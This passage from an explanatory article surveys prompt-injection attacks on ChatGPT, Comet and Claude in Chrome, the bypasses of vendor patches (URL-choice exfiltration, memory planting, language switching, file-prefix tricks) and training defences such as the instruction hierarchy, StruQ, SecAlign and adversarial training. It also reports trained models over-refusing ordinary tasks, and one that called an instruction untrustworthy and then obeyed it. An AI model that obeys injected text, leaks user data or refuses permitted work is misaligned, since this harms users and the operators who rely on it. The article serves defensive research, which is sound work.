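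Earlier attacks of this type got the assistant to append private data to a web address and open it, which sent the data to the attacker's server. OpenAI responded with a rule that ChatGPT could open addresses only exactly as it had received them. In Radware's *ZombieAgent*, the researcher Zvika Babo describes a way around the rule. His injection supplied a set of complete addresses in advance, and the assistant revealed the data through its choice of which ones to open. This complied with the rule because ChatGPT never altered an address. The patch blocked one way of putting private data into a web request, but an assistant that had just read private mail could still contact a stranger's server.

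Babo also got around a rule about memory, the feature that lets ChatGPT keep information from one chat to the next. To stop emails from planting lasting instructions, the rule barred ChatGPT from using memory in a chat where it had already used a connected service such as Gmail. But ChatGPT could still use memory first and then a connected service. Babo planted instructions in memory through a shared file, and in every later chat they made ChatGPT fetch further instructions from an email.

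Radware reported the attack through Bugcrowd on 26 September 2025, eight days after publishing ShadowLeak. Bugcrowd reproduced the attack by 30 September, and OpenAI fixed the problem on 16 December, 81 days after the first report. Radware sells security products and benefits from public concern about such attacks, but Bugcrowd's reproduction and OpenAI's fix support its account. Radware does not describe the fix, so we cannot tell from its report whether OpenAI closed the whole route or blocked only this use of it.

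Separate groups of researchers have bypassed two fixes by Perplexity, which makes the AI browser Comet. Chaikin and Sahib, who work at the competing browser maker Brave, report the earlier case in *Agentic Browser Security*. They hid an injection in a Reddit comment and asked Comet to summarise the page. Comet collected the user's email address and a one-time login code, then posted both in a reply to the comment, where an attacker could use them to take over the user's Perplexity account.

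Brave reported the problem on 25 July 2025, and Perplexity issued a fix two days later. A retest the next day showed that the fix was incomplete. By 13 August the problem seemed to be fixed, and Brave published its report a week later. It then tested Comet again and added a note that Perplexity still had not fully mitigated "the kind of attack described here".

But Perplexity's head of communications said, "This vulnerability is fixed," according to the marketing news site PPC Land. The two statements may be compatible, since Perplexity could have stopped the attack that Brave demonstrated while related attacks still worked, and "vulnerability" can refer to either. PPC Land also reports that two months after the August fix, Brave found that injections could reach Comet through screenshots too. Willison, in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, quotes Brave's conclusion that the problem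 is "not an isolated issue, but a systemic challenge" for AI browsers. Brave's first report does not explain what Perplexity changed in July, so it shows that the fix was incomplete but not why.

The later Comet case is better documented. In Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser*, the attack begins with a calendar invitation. When the user asks Comet to accept the meeting, hidden text in the invitation leads the agent to the attacker's website, and instructions there lead it to files on the user's computer. The agent then sends the contents of a file to the attacker. Some of the instructions were in Hebrew, because the researchers had found that switching languages helped get past Comet's safeguards.

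Zenity, which reported the attack on 22 October 2025, followed the patches closely:

- On 23 January 2026, Perplexity issued a fix that stopped the agent from opening local files through the type of address used in the attack.
- By 27 January, Zenity had found that the agent could reach the same file system if the address began with a different prefix.
- On 11 February, Perplexity issued a second patch, and two days later Zenity confirmed that it worked.

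Perplexity put the final restriction in the browser's code. Users can still open their own files in Comet, but the agent can't, whatever its prompt contains. Zenity calls this a hard boundary. Perplexity also made the agent stricter about asking for confirmation before sensitive actions, which Zenity considers useful but calls a soft boundary.

The hard boundary protects local files even against injections that nobody has written yet, which a list of known attacks could not do. It also removes an intended function, since Comet used to open local files when the user asked it to. The restriction applies only to files, so a malicious invitation that misleads the agent could still direct it to something else, such as a website where the user is logged in.

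### Old attacks and new ones in Anthropic's tests

These cases show that fixes can be too narrow, but not how often, because researchers publish the bypasses they find and have less reason to publish failed attempts. Anthropic's tests of Claude in Chrome give a broader picture, with results for a wide range of attacks as well as for a few specific types.

The wider test in August 2025 had 123 cases covering 29 attack scenarios. The new safeguards reduced the attack success rate from 23.6% to 11.2%. Anthropic also tested a "challenge" set of four browser-specific attack types, including form fields invisible to people and instructions in the title of a browser tab. On this set, the success rate fell from 35.7% to 0%.

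Anthropic had looked for these browser attacks and built safeguards specifically against them, so the 0% shows that it could deal with problems it had already identified. On the wider test, about one attack in nine still succeeded against the same release. Someone who saw only the challenge set results would have been badly misled about how safe the browser was.

The comparison is imperfect because the two sets contained different attacks and Anthropic did not say how many were in the challenge set. Five successes in 14 would give a rate of 35.7%. If the set was that small, a result of zero would be compatible with a true success rate of almost 20%. On the other hand, the tests may overstate the risk for users who kept the normal confirmation requests, because Anthropic ran them all in an autonomous mode, without that extra chance to stop an attack.

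The 2025 figures are out of date. In 2026, Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reported that no attack in the evaluation Anthropic first developed for the pilot succeeded against Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Fable 5, even without extra safeguards around the model. Anthropic then replaced that evaluation with stronger attacks from professional red-teamers. Of the new attacks that reached Opus 5, again without extra safeguards, 3.8% succeeded.

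Older safeguards also did poorly against the new attacks. The attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 17.6% of cases without extra protection, and in 16.7% with the strongest safeguards Anthropic had in November 2025.

Anthropic trains its models on a growing library of injections and adds new attacks when they succeed against a current model. Opus 5 resisted the stronger attacks far better than Opus 4.5 did, which suggests that training on many past exploits can build broader resistance. With the newest safeguards added, no attack succeeded against Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Mythos 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5. Anthropic checked the successful attacks by hand and found that all of them were in low-severity scenarios.

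It is less clear how much of the improvement carries over to unfamiliar attacks. Anthropic does not say whether it excluded the new evaluation's attacks, or close variants of them, from its training library, or whether the red-teamers could revise their attacks after seeing the newest safeguards. The new zeros are good evidence about current attacks, but the old evaluation also ended at zero, and stronger attacks then exposed weaknesses it had missed.

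### What fast patching can achieve

A vendor can do much more with an exploit than write a rule against one string. OpenAI's rapid response loop for Atlas starts when its automated attacker finds a new class of successful injection. OpenAI then trains a new version of the agent against the attacker, prioritizing attacks that the current agent fails to resist. It also studies the record of each attack for improvements outside the model, such as better monitoring, clearer safety instructions or new limits in the surrounding software. It can also imitate techniques it sees criminals using and put them through the same process.

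Because OpenAI runs the model itself, it can protect all Atlas users at once without waiting for them to install anything. An attack built for the old version may be useless the next day.

OpenAI says it aims to make attacks more difficult and expensive, which does not require a complete defence. Suppose an attacker spends c to find an exploit, then earns g a day until the vendor fixes it after T days. The attacker's profit is gT − c. The loop is meant to raise c, by removing the exploits that are easiest to find, and to reduce T. Once gT is less than c, the attack is no longer profitable, even though working injections still exist. This simple model fits criminals who need to reach many victims over a long period.

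Reacting quickly works much less well against targeted attacks. Someone who wants one company's contract can profit from a single success, so it hardly matters how soon the vendor reacts afterwards. The attacker can also do most of the development in private. Zenity Labs used one account as the attacker and another as the victim, and refined its invitation until it worked reliably with many different user requests. After that, one attempt against the real target could be enough. Zenity points out that this practice is noisy and gives vendors a good opportunity to notice an attacker. David C likewise recommends looking for failed tool calls, which may come from someone still developing an attack. Vendors can only detect attackers this way if they practise on the live service.

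Even with its loop, OpenAI expects that prompt injection, like online scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and it says the nature of the problem makes deterministic security guarantees challenging. Gavish, at Google, takes a similar view. OpenAI has not published how long a round of the loop takes or how far it reduces the success rate of unfamiliar attacks, the two figures that would show whether OpenAI is keeping ahead of attackers. ZombieAgent took 81 days to fix, which shows that T can be long when a report comes from outside, although that case concerned ChatGPT's connected services and not the Atlas browser.

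### Where the comparison with ordinary software breaks down

Patching is normal in software security, and OpenAI says its loop applies a familiar lesson from that field, which is to test real systems under pressure, react to failures and ship fixes. Few people would call a web browser hopeless because its makers keep repairing it. But repairs to ordinary software can sometimes close a whole class of exploits, which repairs to a language model so far cannot do.

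When an ordinary program mishandles an input, a programmer can trace it through the code to the faulty step. Correcting that step can protect against every input that reaches it, including ones nobody has tried. Parameterised queries do this for SQL injection. David C gives another example from hardware, where some ARM processors can tag areas of memory with their purpose and enforce the separation between them.

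A language model obeys an injected instruction because of the same training that makes it follow the user's instructions, so there is no faulty line of code to fix. Developers cannot remove the model's ability to follow instructions without making the assistant useless. They can train it to respond differently to the exploit and to similar text, but they then have to test which other texts the change affects.

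Ordinary patches can also be too narrow. Perplexity's January fix for Comet was a restriction in code, and Zenity bypassed it within four days by changing the start of an address. This mistake was easier to repair because a browser accepts a limited number of address types, and programmers can check them all. Nobody can make a similar list of all the stories that might work on a model. A patch to the software around a model can therefore close a route completely if its designers find every way into it, while a patch to the model itself makes attacks less likely to succeed.

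Even a vulnerability with a complete fix can cause harm for years, as SQL injection did. Researchers described these attacks in the 1990s, but according to David C they peaked only around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had protected them. Safer defaults made the attacks rare, but only after a decade of break-ins and data leaks. David C fears a similar wave of attacks as companies add generative AI to most of their applications.

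## Training models to rank instructions by their source

Training an assistant on one exploit teaches it to resist that exploit and possibly similar ones. Since 2024, developers have also tried to teach their models a more general rule, that an instruction's authority depends on its source, regardless of its wording. A model that reliably followed this rule would resist injections that nobody has written yet.

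### The instruction hierarchy

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) compared the models of the time to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. It proposed ranking instructions by source instead, with the system message first, then the user's message, then the model's own earlier output, and tool output last. OpenAI has since added a rank for the developer between the system and the user.

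A model should still follow a low-ranked instruction if it fits the purpose set by higher-ranked ones. If a developer sets up a bot to sell cars, the bot should comply when a user asks it to speak Spanish, but not when the user tells it that it is now a gardening helper. Wallace and colleagues call the first kind of instruction aligned and the second misaligned, and they count unrelated requests as misaligned too. The model should carry on as if a misaligned instruction were absent, and refuse only if it has no other way to proceed.

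"The Instruction Hierarchy" builds its training examples in opposite ways for aligned and misaligned instructions. For aligned instructions, it splits a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts and places them at different ranks. The target is the response the model would give if the whole request were in the system message. For misaligned instructions, the target is the response the model would give if it had never seen the lower-ranked text. In the browsing examples, a red-team model added instructions to search results, and the target remained the original answer to the user's question. The training therefore rewards the model for finishing the user's task, and noticing the attack and stopping is not enough to match the target.

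Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on these examples and compared it with a version that had similar training without them. Robustness rose by up to 63% on the main tests. It also rose by up to 34% against attacks they had deliberately left out of training, including jailbreaks and injections through tools other than the browser, which showed that training on some attacks could help against others. Simply describing the ranking in the system message worked much less well. GPT-3.5 Turbo is long obsolete, and even then Wallace and colleagues expected powerful attacks to succeed against their model.

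The training also led to over-refusal, meaning that the new model refused or ignored more requests that it should have carried out. It did worse on two sets of harmless requests, one with innocent questions about the system message and one with permitted requests that looked like jailbreaks. Both sets were designed to provoke this mistake, and Wallace and colleagues expected little effect in ordinary use.

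The training data was also stricter than the definition of an aligned instruction. Under that definition, a web page link inviting the reader to click for a basketball score is aligned. In the data, however, every instruction in search results or tool output counted as misaligned. This rule is simpler to train, but it is wrong whenever a user wants the assistant to follow instructions in a document.

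Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, write OpenAI's newer ranking as a procedure. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the set of responses that the i-th role would accept, counting down from the system. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if that intersection contains at least one response, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

Suppose the system message requires valid JSON, a strict data format, and the user asks for French. The model can follow both instructions by writing JSON with French text. If a web page then contains an instruction to write plain prose, no response can satisfy all three, so the model ignores the web page's instruction.

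Read literally, this procedure settles only direct conflicts. A user might ask for a summary of a web page that contains an instruction to send a file somewhere. One response could satisfy both requests, so the procedure would allow the page's instruction unless a higher-ranked message forbids it. Wallace and colleagues' 2024 definition avoids this gap because it counts unrelated instructions as misaligned.

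Models also learn the ranking from data that nobody designed to teach it. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) notes that responses in the recorded conversations used for training nearly always obey the system prompt. The more firmly a model learns to trust a privileged marker, the more damage results if the surrounding software puts that marker on an attacker's text.

### StruQ: separators that an attacker cannot copy

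Markers can reliably show which text has authority only if outsiders cannot forge them. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) combined protected markers with training shortly before OpenAI published its hierarchy. It has only two ranks, instructions and data, which the application supplies separately.

An ordinary program, the front end, joins the instructions and the data with separators made of tokens reserved for this purpose. It first deletes anything in the data that would turn into a reserved token, and repeats the deletion until nothing changes, since removing one forged separator could join the halves of another. An attacker can still write something that resembles a separator, so the model has to learn to ignore imitations.

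The training set starts from ordinary pairs of requests and answers. Half stay unchanged to preserve the model's general ability. In a quarter, the data section gains a second instruction copied from another example. In the last quarter, it gains an imitation separator, a fake answer to the first request, and then a new instruction, so that the first task appears complete. Examples without a data section stay unchanged. The target is always the answer to the original request. The added instructions don't need to be malicious, because harmless ones also teach the model to ignore instructions in the data section.

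Chen and colleagues tested two 7-billion-parameter models on 208 cases per attack. An attack that used the real separators to fake a completed task succeeded in 96% of cases against the undefended models and in none against the models trained with StruQ. No hand-written attack succeeded against the StruQ models in more than 2% of cases, and the training cut the models' usefulness little or not at all.

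Attacks optimised by a program succeeded far more often. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, the white-box search method, still worked in 58% of cases against one model and 56% against the other. A method that uses a language model to rewrite the injection worked in 9% and 36%. Chen and colleagues think this is because the injections in the training set were unrelated to the user's request, while the optimised ones were often related to it. Of the rewritten injections, 68% were close in meaning to the original instruction. StruQ had taught the models to ignore an abrupt change of subject more reliably than an instruction that blended in.

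### SecAlign: training on the wrong answer as well

*SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) examines a weakness in StruQ's training objective. StruQ minimises −log p(y_w | x), where x is the full input including the injection and y_w is the answer to the user's request. This only makes the right answer more likely. In a program that sorts pictures into cats and dogs, making "cat" more likely makes "dog" less likely. But a language model with a vocabulary of V tokens has V^L possible responses of length L, so the right answer can become more likely without the attacker's becoming much less likely.

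SecAlign therefore also shows the model the wrong answer, y_l, which responds to the injection. It uses direct preference optimisation, a standard method for training a model to prefer one response to another. The loss for each example is

L = −log σ( β log[π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] ).

- π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives response y to input x, and θ stands for its weights.
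- π_ref(y | x) is the same probability under a frozen copy from before this training.
- β controls how strongly changes from the frozen copy count. SecAlign sets it to 0.1.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

In Chen and colleagues' example, the instruction asks for a Python function that performs the task in the data. The data describes how to determine whether a number is prime, then ends with an unrelated question about whether dinosaurs exist. The preferred response, y_w, is the function, and the rejected response, y_l, is a sentence explaining that dinosaurs are extinct.

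At the start, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so both ratios are 1, their logarithms are 0, and the loss is −log σ(0), or about 0.69. Suppose training then leaves the function as likely as before but lowers the log-probability of the dinosaur answer by 20. The expression in the outer brackets becomes 0.1 × 0 − 0.1 × (−20) = 2. Since σ(2) is about 0.88, the loss falls to about 0.13. If the dinosaur answer had become more likely instead, the loss would have risen above 0.69.

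The loss depends on the gap between the log-probabilities of the right answer and the injected one, so it can fall even when both answers become less likely, as long as the injected one drops faster. Developers therefore have to check that the right answer stays likely. It did in the SecAlign experiments, while the average log-probability of the injected answer fell to about −300, compared with −140 under StruQ.

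The training pairs take almost no work to make. The injected instruction comes from another example in the same public dataset, and that example's existing answer becomes the rejected response, y_l. Nine in ten training attacks append the injected instruction, and the rest use a fake completed task.

Chen and colleagues then compared the two methods on two models that had already had commercial instruction training. The strongest optimised attacks succeeded against StruQ in 27% and 45% of cases, and against SecAlign in 1% and 8%. Hand-written attacks never succeeded against SecAlign. The optimised attacks looked nothing like the training examples, so the result is good evidence that SecAlign generalises. But in the main tests the attacker's goal was always to make the model print one fixed word, which is far from the harmful tool calls that attackers want from an agent. *May I have your Attention?*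 (2025), a paper on breaking such defences with attacks tailored to the model's architecture, acknowledges that SecAlign stops almost all injections made with Greedy Coordinate Gradient. These results cover only particular search methods, and others had yet to be tried.

*Meta-SecAlign* (2025), the successor to SecAlign, keeps the preference loss but changes the training examples. SecAlign always put the injected instruction at the end of the data, so a model could achieve a low loss by ignoring whatever came last. *Meta-SecAlign* varies the position. It also has the original model write both answers, one to the user's request and one to the injection, instead of taking them from the dataset. The two answers then differ mainly in which instruction they follow, so training is less likely to change the model's style or general ability. The trained model takes no longer to run than an undefended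 one. The method produced an open model with 70 billion parameters. Nasr and colleagues later used an adaptive attack to raise the attack success rate against this model from 2% to 96%.

*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends preference training to a longer ranking, with five levels. Its loss function weights violations by severity, so overriding a platform's safety rules is penalized more than a conflict lower in the ranking.

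### IH-Challenge: simple tasks and hard attacks

Reinforcement learning gives a model more freedom than training on fixed pairs of answers, because the model writes its own responses and training reinforces the good ones. Guo and colleagues describe how scoring these responses can go wrong. A model may fail because the task was too difficult, even though it followed the right instruction. If another language model acts as judge, the model in training can learn to fool it. A model can also get a high score by refusing everything that looks suspicious.

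IH-Challenge, an OpenAI training set, uses deliberately easy tasks. A high-priority message might require valid JSON or forbid the model to reveal a PIN. The attacker fills an empty slot below it with a lower-priority message. A short Python program checks whether the model's response obeys the high-priority message. The check does not depend on the contents of the slot, so an attacker cannot use them to make the program accept a disobedient response.

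During training, a second model without safety guardrails fills the slot with an attack, which it revises against the current version of the defender, up to a fixed budget. The defender then responds several times to the final attack, and training makes the responses that pass more likely. The attacker's weights never change, but its attacks get harder as training goes on because it has to beat a better defender.

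One of the four groups of tasks is meant to prevent over-refusal and contains harmless requests that look forbidden. For example, the high-priority message may give a password and state that it is not confidential. The model fails if it refuses to reveal the password.

Guo and colleagues measured what happened without this group:

| Average score | All four groups | Without the over-refusal group |
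|---|---|---|
| Robustness to conflicting instructions | 94.1% | 95.7% |
| Correct handling of harmless requests | 95.0% | 83.1% |
| Safety | 95.7% | 97.4% |
| Helpfulness in safety tests | 77.3% | 61.3% |

The model that refused too much would have looked better if the evaluation had measured only robustness and safety. A low attack success rate therefore means little without a measure of how often the model still does what its user wants.

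The full training raised GPT-5-Mini's average robustness across 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. Its scores on science and mathematics hardly changed. Even with the extra tasks, its win rate against an older OpenAI model on typical chat questions fell from 71% to 66%, and a measure of whether users liked its style fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

The improvement carried over to agents, although the training tasks were much simpler than an agent's work. The share of injections resisted rose from 44% to 100% on a fixed internal set, which included attempts to make an agent send malicious emails. On a public test, CyberSecEval 2, the share rose only from 88% to 91%.

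Training made attacks by people who could revise their attempts less successful, but did not stop them. OpenAI paid 127 remote workers to attack IH-Challenge tasks. Those who beat a given combination of task type and system shared a bounty, usually $510. The workers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one, even though they averaged more attempts per task against the trained model (52, compared with 33). The success rate per attempt fell from 1.5% to 0.4%. These were new attacks on familiar kinds of task, so the results are weaker evidence about unfamiliar ones.

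Guo and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against the finished model, with the model's weights frozen. The attacker's success rate started low and climbed steadily. The model had learned to resist the attacks used in its training and many others, but an attacker with enough training could still find some that worked.

### Do models perceive where text comes from?

All these methods depend on the model registering the marker around a passage. When Ye and colleagues relabelled users' text as tool output, their classifiers, applied to the models' internal activity, still identified the text as the user's. They then examined which cues had overridden the marker.

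One experiment used a conversation about gardening that included the model's own reasoning. The classifier gave the reasoning passage an 85% probability of being reasoning with the correct markers, 83% with all markers removed, and 85% with the whole conversation wrapped in user markers. The passage's style was enough for the classifier to identify it as reasoning, and the contradictory markers had almost no effect.

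Simply stating that a command came from the user could also work. Ye and colleagues framed a command on a web page in 212 ways and ranked the framings by how strongly the command registered as user text. The framings that stated it came from the user were 24% of the total but made up all of the top 5%. For system prompts, position mattered most. Text registered less strongly as system text the further it was from the beginning, even when the researchers inserted system markers. This may help explain why long system prompts lose their influence.

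Once text passed as the model's own reasoning, its content hardly mattered. Ye and colleagues forged reasoning that gave absurd grounds for approving forbidden requests, such as the colour of the user's shirt. These forgeries worked 60% of the time, compared with 63% for those that gave plausible grounds.

Ye and colleagues distinguish two ways a model might resist an injection. It might perceive that a passage is tool output and treat any command in it as data, which would work for attacks it has never seen. Or it might recognise the command as a familiar type of attack. Because the models perceived roles poorly yet ignored most plain injections, Ye and colleagues conclude that current defences rely on memorising attacks.

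This would also explain why over-refusal is so hard to avoid. If a model resists data theft by treating uploads as suspicious, it will be less likely to comply when its own user asks for an upload. Similarly, if it learns to treat text that resembles reasoning as untrustworthy, it has to treat its own reasoning the same way.

The finding means that training on role markers can teach a model to ignore the injections in the training set without improving its internal representation of who wrote each piece of text. Developers could check for this by running the classifiers before and after training, which Ye and colleagues propose as future work.

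Their conclusion about memorisation goes somewhat beyond the evidence. A linear classifier may miss information that a model holds in a more complicated form. A model could also ignore a command because carrying it out would do nothing for the user's request, which requires neither reading the marker correctly nor remembering similar attacks.

### Checking actions against the user's task

In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) train models to reason in writing before each action. Their method, RETA, requires this reasoning to identify anything in the latest tool output that tries to redirect the model, and to show that the next tool calls follow from the user's request alone. However an attacker rewords an email, the request that the model checks its actions against stays the same.

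In the first stage of training, an attacker model produces injections that work on an undefended model and earns extra reward for strategies unlike those already collected. In the second, the defender trains on the successful attacks. It receives one reward for not doing the attacker's task, another for completing the user's task, and a third, with less weight, for reasoning that satisfies both conditions.

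A smaller experiment isolated the effect of reasoning. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, unfamiliar fixed attacks succeeded 33.3% of the time before training, 19.6% after ordinary fine-tuning on attacks, and 4.2% when the training examples also contained the reasoning. Attacks by an adaptive search program succeeded 57.5%, 40% and 27.5% of the time, respectively.

He and colleagues tested the full method on AgentDojo after training on tasks from other settings, such as shopping and GitHub. The results for Qwen3-4B were:

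| Defence | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks | User's task done under adaptive attack | User's task done with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 32.1% | 57.5% | 61.9% |
| Meta SecAlign | 3.5% | 12.5% | 69.2% | 64.9% |
| RETA | 2.9% | 2.9% | 55.8% | 60.8% |

RETA and Meta SecAlign perform almost equally against fixed attacks, but RETA does better against adaptive ones. The adaptive column averages six kinds of attack, with 40 cases each. Of those 240 attacks, about 7 succeeded against RETA and about 30 against Meta SecAlign. The difference was smaller on the other model, Llama-3.1-8B, where about 9 succeeded against RETA and about 12 against Meta SecAlign.

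The average across the adaptive attacks is a mild test, however. He and colleagues chose the 40 cases because the undefended model was vulnerable in them, yet the six adaptive attacks succeeded no more often against that model than the fixed attacks did, so some of the six must have been weak. The strongest, a search program like the one Nasr and colleagues used, succeeded against RETA in 3 of the 40 cases. With so few cases, the true success rate could be as high as 20%.

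RETA also makes the assistant somewhat less useful. Under adaptive attack, the Qwen model finished the user's task less often than with Meta SecAlign, and the written reasoning makes every action slower and more expensive. He and colleagues traced many of the unfinished tasks to excessive caution. For example, an assistant paying a bill needs to get the amount from the bill, but the model sometimes treated such details as unsafe because they came from an outside source, and abandoned the task.

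In some of the successful attacks, the model wrote that an instruction was untrustworthy and then carried it out anyway. The training had rewarded the final outcome and the quality of the reasoning separately, and nothing checked that each action matched the reasoning before it.

### What fixed examples can teach

If every injection in a training set looks hostile and arrives through a tool, a model can earn full reward either by ignoring commands in tool output or by ignoring commands that look hostile. It may learn either rule or some mixture. The difference appears only when an injected command looks innocent or a user's command looks like an attack.

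Better training examples can stop a model from learning some of the wrong rules. StruQ and SecAlign inject ordinary questions, so a model cannot succeed by spotting hostile language. Meta SecAlign varies where the injected questions appear, so the model cannot rely on position either. IH-Challenge adds harmless requests that resemble attacks. A developer can check the result by giving a model the same instruction once from the user and once inside a web page. A model that has learned to rank instructions by source will follow it only when it comes from the user, while one that has learned to recognise attacks will respond the same way both times.

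But each of these corrections removes a shortcut that somebody had already thought of. Training on more attacks does not necessarily help. When He and colleagues added examples from RL-Hammer, the trained attacker, to a set of fixed ones, the new examples clustered around two templates. After training, the model resisted those templates better, but the success rate of one unfamiliar family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%, and the model completed fewer of its users' tasks.

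The GPT-Red paper, by Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI, reports the same limit in the company's own data, where collections of attacks from people, prompted models and real incidents are small enough for models to overfit. An overfitted model learns the particular patterns in those attacks but stays vulnerable to an attacker who adapts. Fixed examples can teach a model what the markers mean and to habitually finish the user's task, and the held-out tests show that this helps against some attacks it has never met. But they can't include attacks that someone devises after studying the finished model, so OpenAI has turned to self-play, in which the attacker keeps learning too.

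## Training models against an attacker that learns

Adversarial training means training a model on attacks and rewarding it for resisting them while it does its job. Early work on it dealt with images. An attacker could alter a photograph too slightly for a person to notice and still make a program put it in the wrong category. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the defender's task as one objective:

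min_θ E_(x,y)∼D [ max_(δ∈S) L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

- x is an image, y is its correct label, and D is the distribution that such pairs come from. E is the average over those pairs.
- θ stands for the model's weights.
- δ is the attacker's change to the image. S is the set of changes the attacker may make, such as those that shift each pixel by no more than a small amount.
- L is the loss, a number that is high when the model gives a wrong answer.

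In the inner part (max), the attacker looks for the allowed change that raises the loss the most. In the outer part (min), the developer looks for weights for which even that change does little harm. Training alternates between the two. A search attacks the current model, the developer updates the weights on the altered images, and the next search attacks the updated model.

If the worst loss in this objective is near zero, no change in S fools the model, including changes that nobody has tried. But we can conclude this only if the search finds the worst change. Mądry and colleagues checked their search on five images by starting it from 100,000 random points near each one. It ended at many different altered images with almost the same loss, so more searching of this kind was unlikely to find anything much worse, though they could not rule out rare exceptions.

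Their best models still classified 89% of handwritten digits and 46% of small colour photographs correctly under the strongest attacks the researchers tried. Eight years later, Shi, Lin and colleagues noted in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) that formal guarantees against the worst case existed only for small models in toy settings.

### Why the worst text is hard to find

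The same objective fits prompt injection with two changes. A, the set of all texts an attacker could place where the assistant will read them, replaces S, and the loss is high whenever the assistant carries out the injection or drops the user's task. The inner search then becomes much harder. S is a small region around one image, so the search can start from the original and move in small steps that raise the loss. A has no natural starting point, because a malicious email need not resemble any honest one, and words can't be changed by tiny amounts as pixel values can.

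The search also gets little guidance from failed attempts. Shi and colleagues tried a method from jailbreak research in which a language model scores how close each response comes to the attacker's goal, but the scoring model could not rank failed injections sensibly. For instance, the target often sent an email to the right address with "PLACEHOLDER" where the user's private data should have been, and even the researchers could not tell whether such an attack was worth developing. For one of their attacks, they switched to counting how many edits would turn the target's output into the intended tool call.

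Developers therefore cannot compute the inner maximum for text. Instead, they build the strongest attacker they can and train the model on the attacks it finds. A low loss then shows that this attacker can no longer find successful attacks, which is little evidence of robustness if the attacker is weak.

### Google's adversarial fine-tuning of Gemini

Shi and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, gave Gemini access to a simulated user's mail or calendar, along with a conversation that contained a passport number, a social security number or a password reset token. The user asked Gemini to summarize the latest email or a meeting invitation, which contained the injection. The attack succeeded if Gemini used another tool to send the private detail to the attacker.

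The attacker does not know the detail or the rest of the conversation, so one injection has to work in many different conversations. The researchers developed each injection on one group of invented conversations and tested it on others. Their attack success rate is the share of test conversations in which the best injection worked. They automated four attacks:

- Actor-Critic uses one model to write injections and another to suggest improvements, guided by the probability that the target would make the desired tool call.
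- Beam Search starts with a plain request and adds random tokens to the end, keeping those that raise this probability.
- TAP, short for Tree of Attacks with Pruning, needs only the target's output and uses the edit count as its score.
- Linear Generation shows a model past successes and asks it to adapt them to new scenarios. It can produce thousands of varied injections, so Google used it mainly for training data.

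In every setting, at least one of the first three attacks succeeded in over 70% of test conversations against an undefended version of Gemini 2.0. Producing a highly successful injection cost less than $10.

To train Gemini 2.5, Google generated conversations with varied tools and private details, then inserted thousands of injections that had worked. To get a good response to each one, it ran the model again with a warning in the prompt and discarded the cases where the attack still succeeded. A separate model checked that each remaining response did what the user had asked. Since the responses came from the model itself, training on them was less likely to damage its general quality. Google fine-tuned Gemini on these examples and added reinforcement learning.

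Google included the email tool in training and left out the calendar tool. The researchers then ran the attacks on the new model, developing fresh injections against it, with these success rates for passport numbers:

| Attack | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
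| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The average fell from about 89% to 42%. Gemini 2.5 resisted nearly all of Beam Search's random tokens, but attacks in ordinary language still often worked, and TAP was almost as effective as before on the calendar tool. Shi and colleagues think Gemini 2.5's greater capability made it harder to protect from these attacks. They had previously found that a model that follows instructions better can be easier to attack. Because Gemini 2.5 differed from Gemini 2.0 in many other ways, the table cannot isolate the effect of the adversarial training.

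Gemini 2.5 looked much more robust against a static attack set than against adaptive attacks. Google replayed 1,799 prompts containing injections developed against Gemini 2.0, for five tools not included in the adversarial fine-tuning, and the attack success rate fell from 92% to 18%. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness without the adaptive tests.

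These tests covered the model alone, without the other protections in Google's products. When the researchers added a warning to the prompt, TAP's success rate on the calendar tool fell to 6.2%. They used the same attack algorithms for training and testing, so they consider it impossible to quantify the protection against other kinds of attack. Google has since replaced both models.

Shi and colleagues report that adversarial training caused no noticeable loss of general ability. At launch, the trained Gemini 2.5 model matched other top models on LMArena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers. This is good evidence that adversarial training need not ruin a model, but it cannot rule out a small loss, because LMArena did not rank a version of Gemini 2.5 without that training.

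Anthropic trains Claude with reinforcement learning on injections in simulated web content, rewarding it for identifying malicious instructions and refusing to follow them, even when they look authoritative or urgent. Anthropic then tested its models with a program that combined known attack techniques and had 100 attempts per environment. Without extra safeguards, 8.0% of the attacks that Claude Opus 4.5 encountered succeeded, compared with 13.8% for Sonnet 4.5. Because these are different models, the gap does not measure the effect of the training. Anthropic's later models do much better. Anthropic does not say whether the injections in training changed as Claude improved.

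The worst attack depends on the model's weights, so a training set built from attacks on an older model approximates the inner maximum only for that model. Once training changes the weights, the worst attack may be one that failed before, and a fixed set won't contain it.

### How GPT-Red trains

OpenAI's solution is self-play with one attacker and several defenders. Wallace and colleagues used it to train GPT-Red, a model that specialises in attacking other models. One round works as follows:

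1. The training system selects a task, such as summarising unread mail, and one defender from a pool of models.
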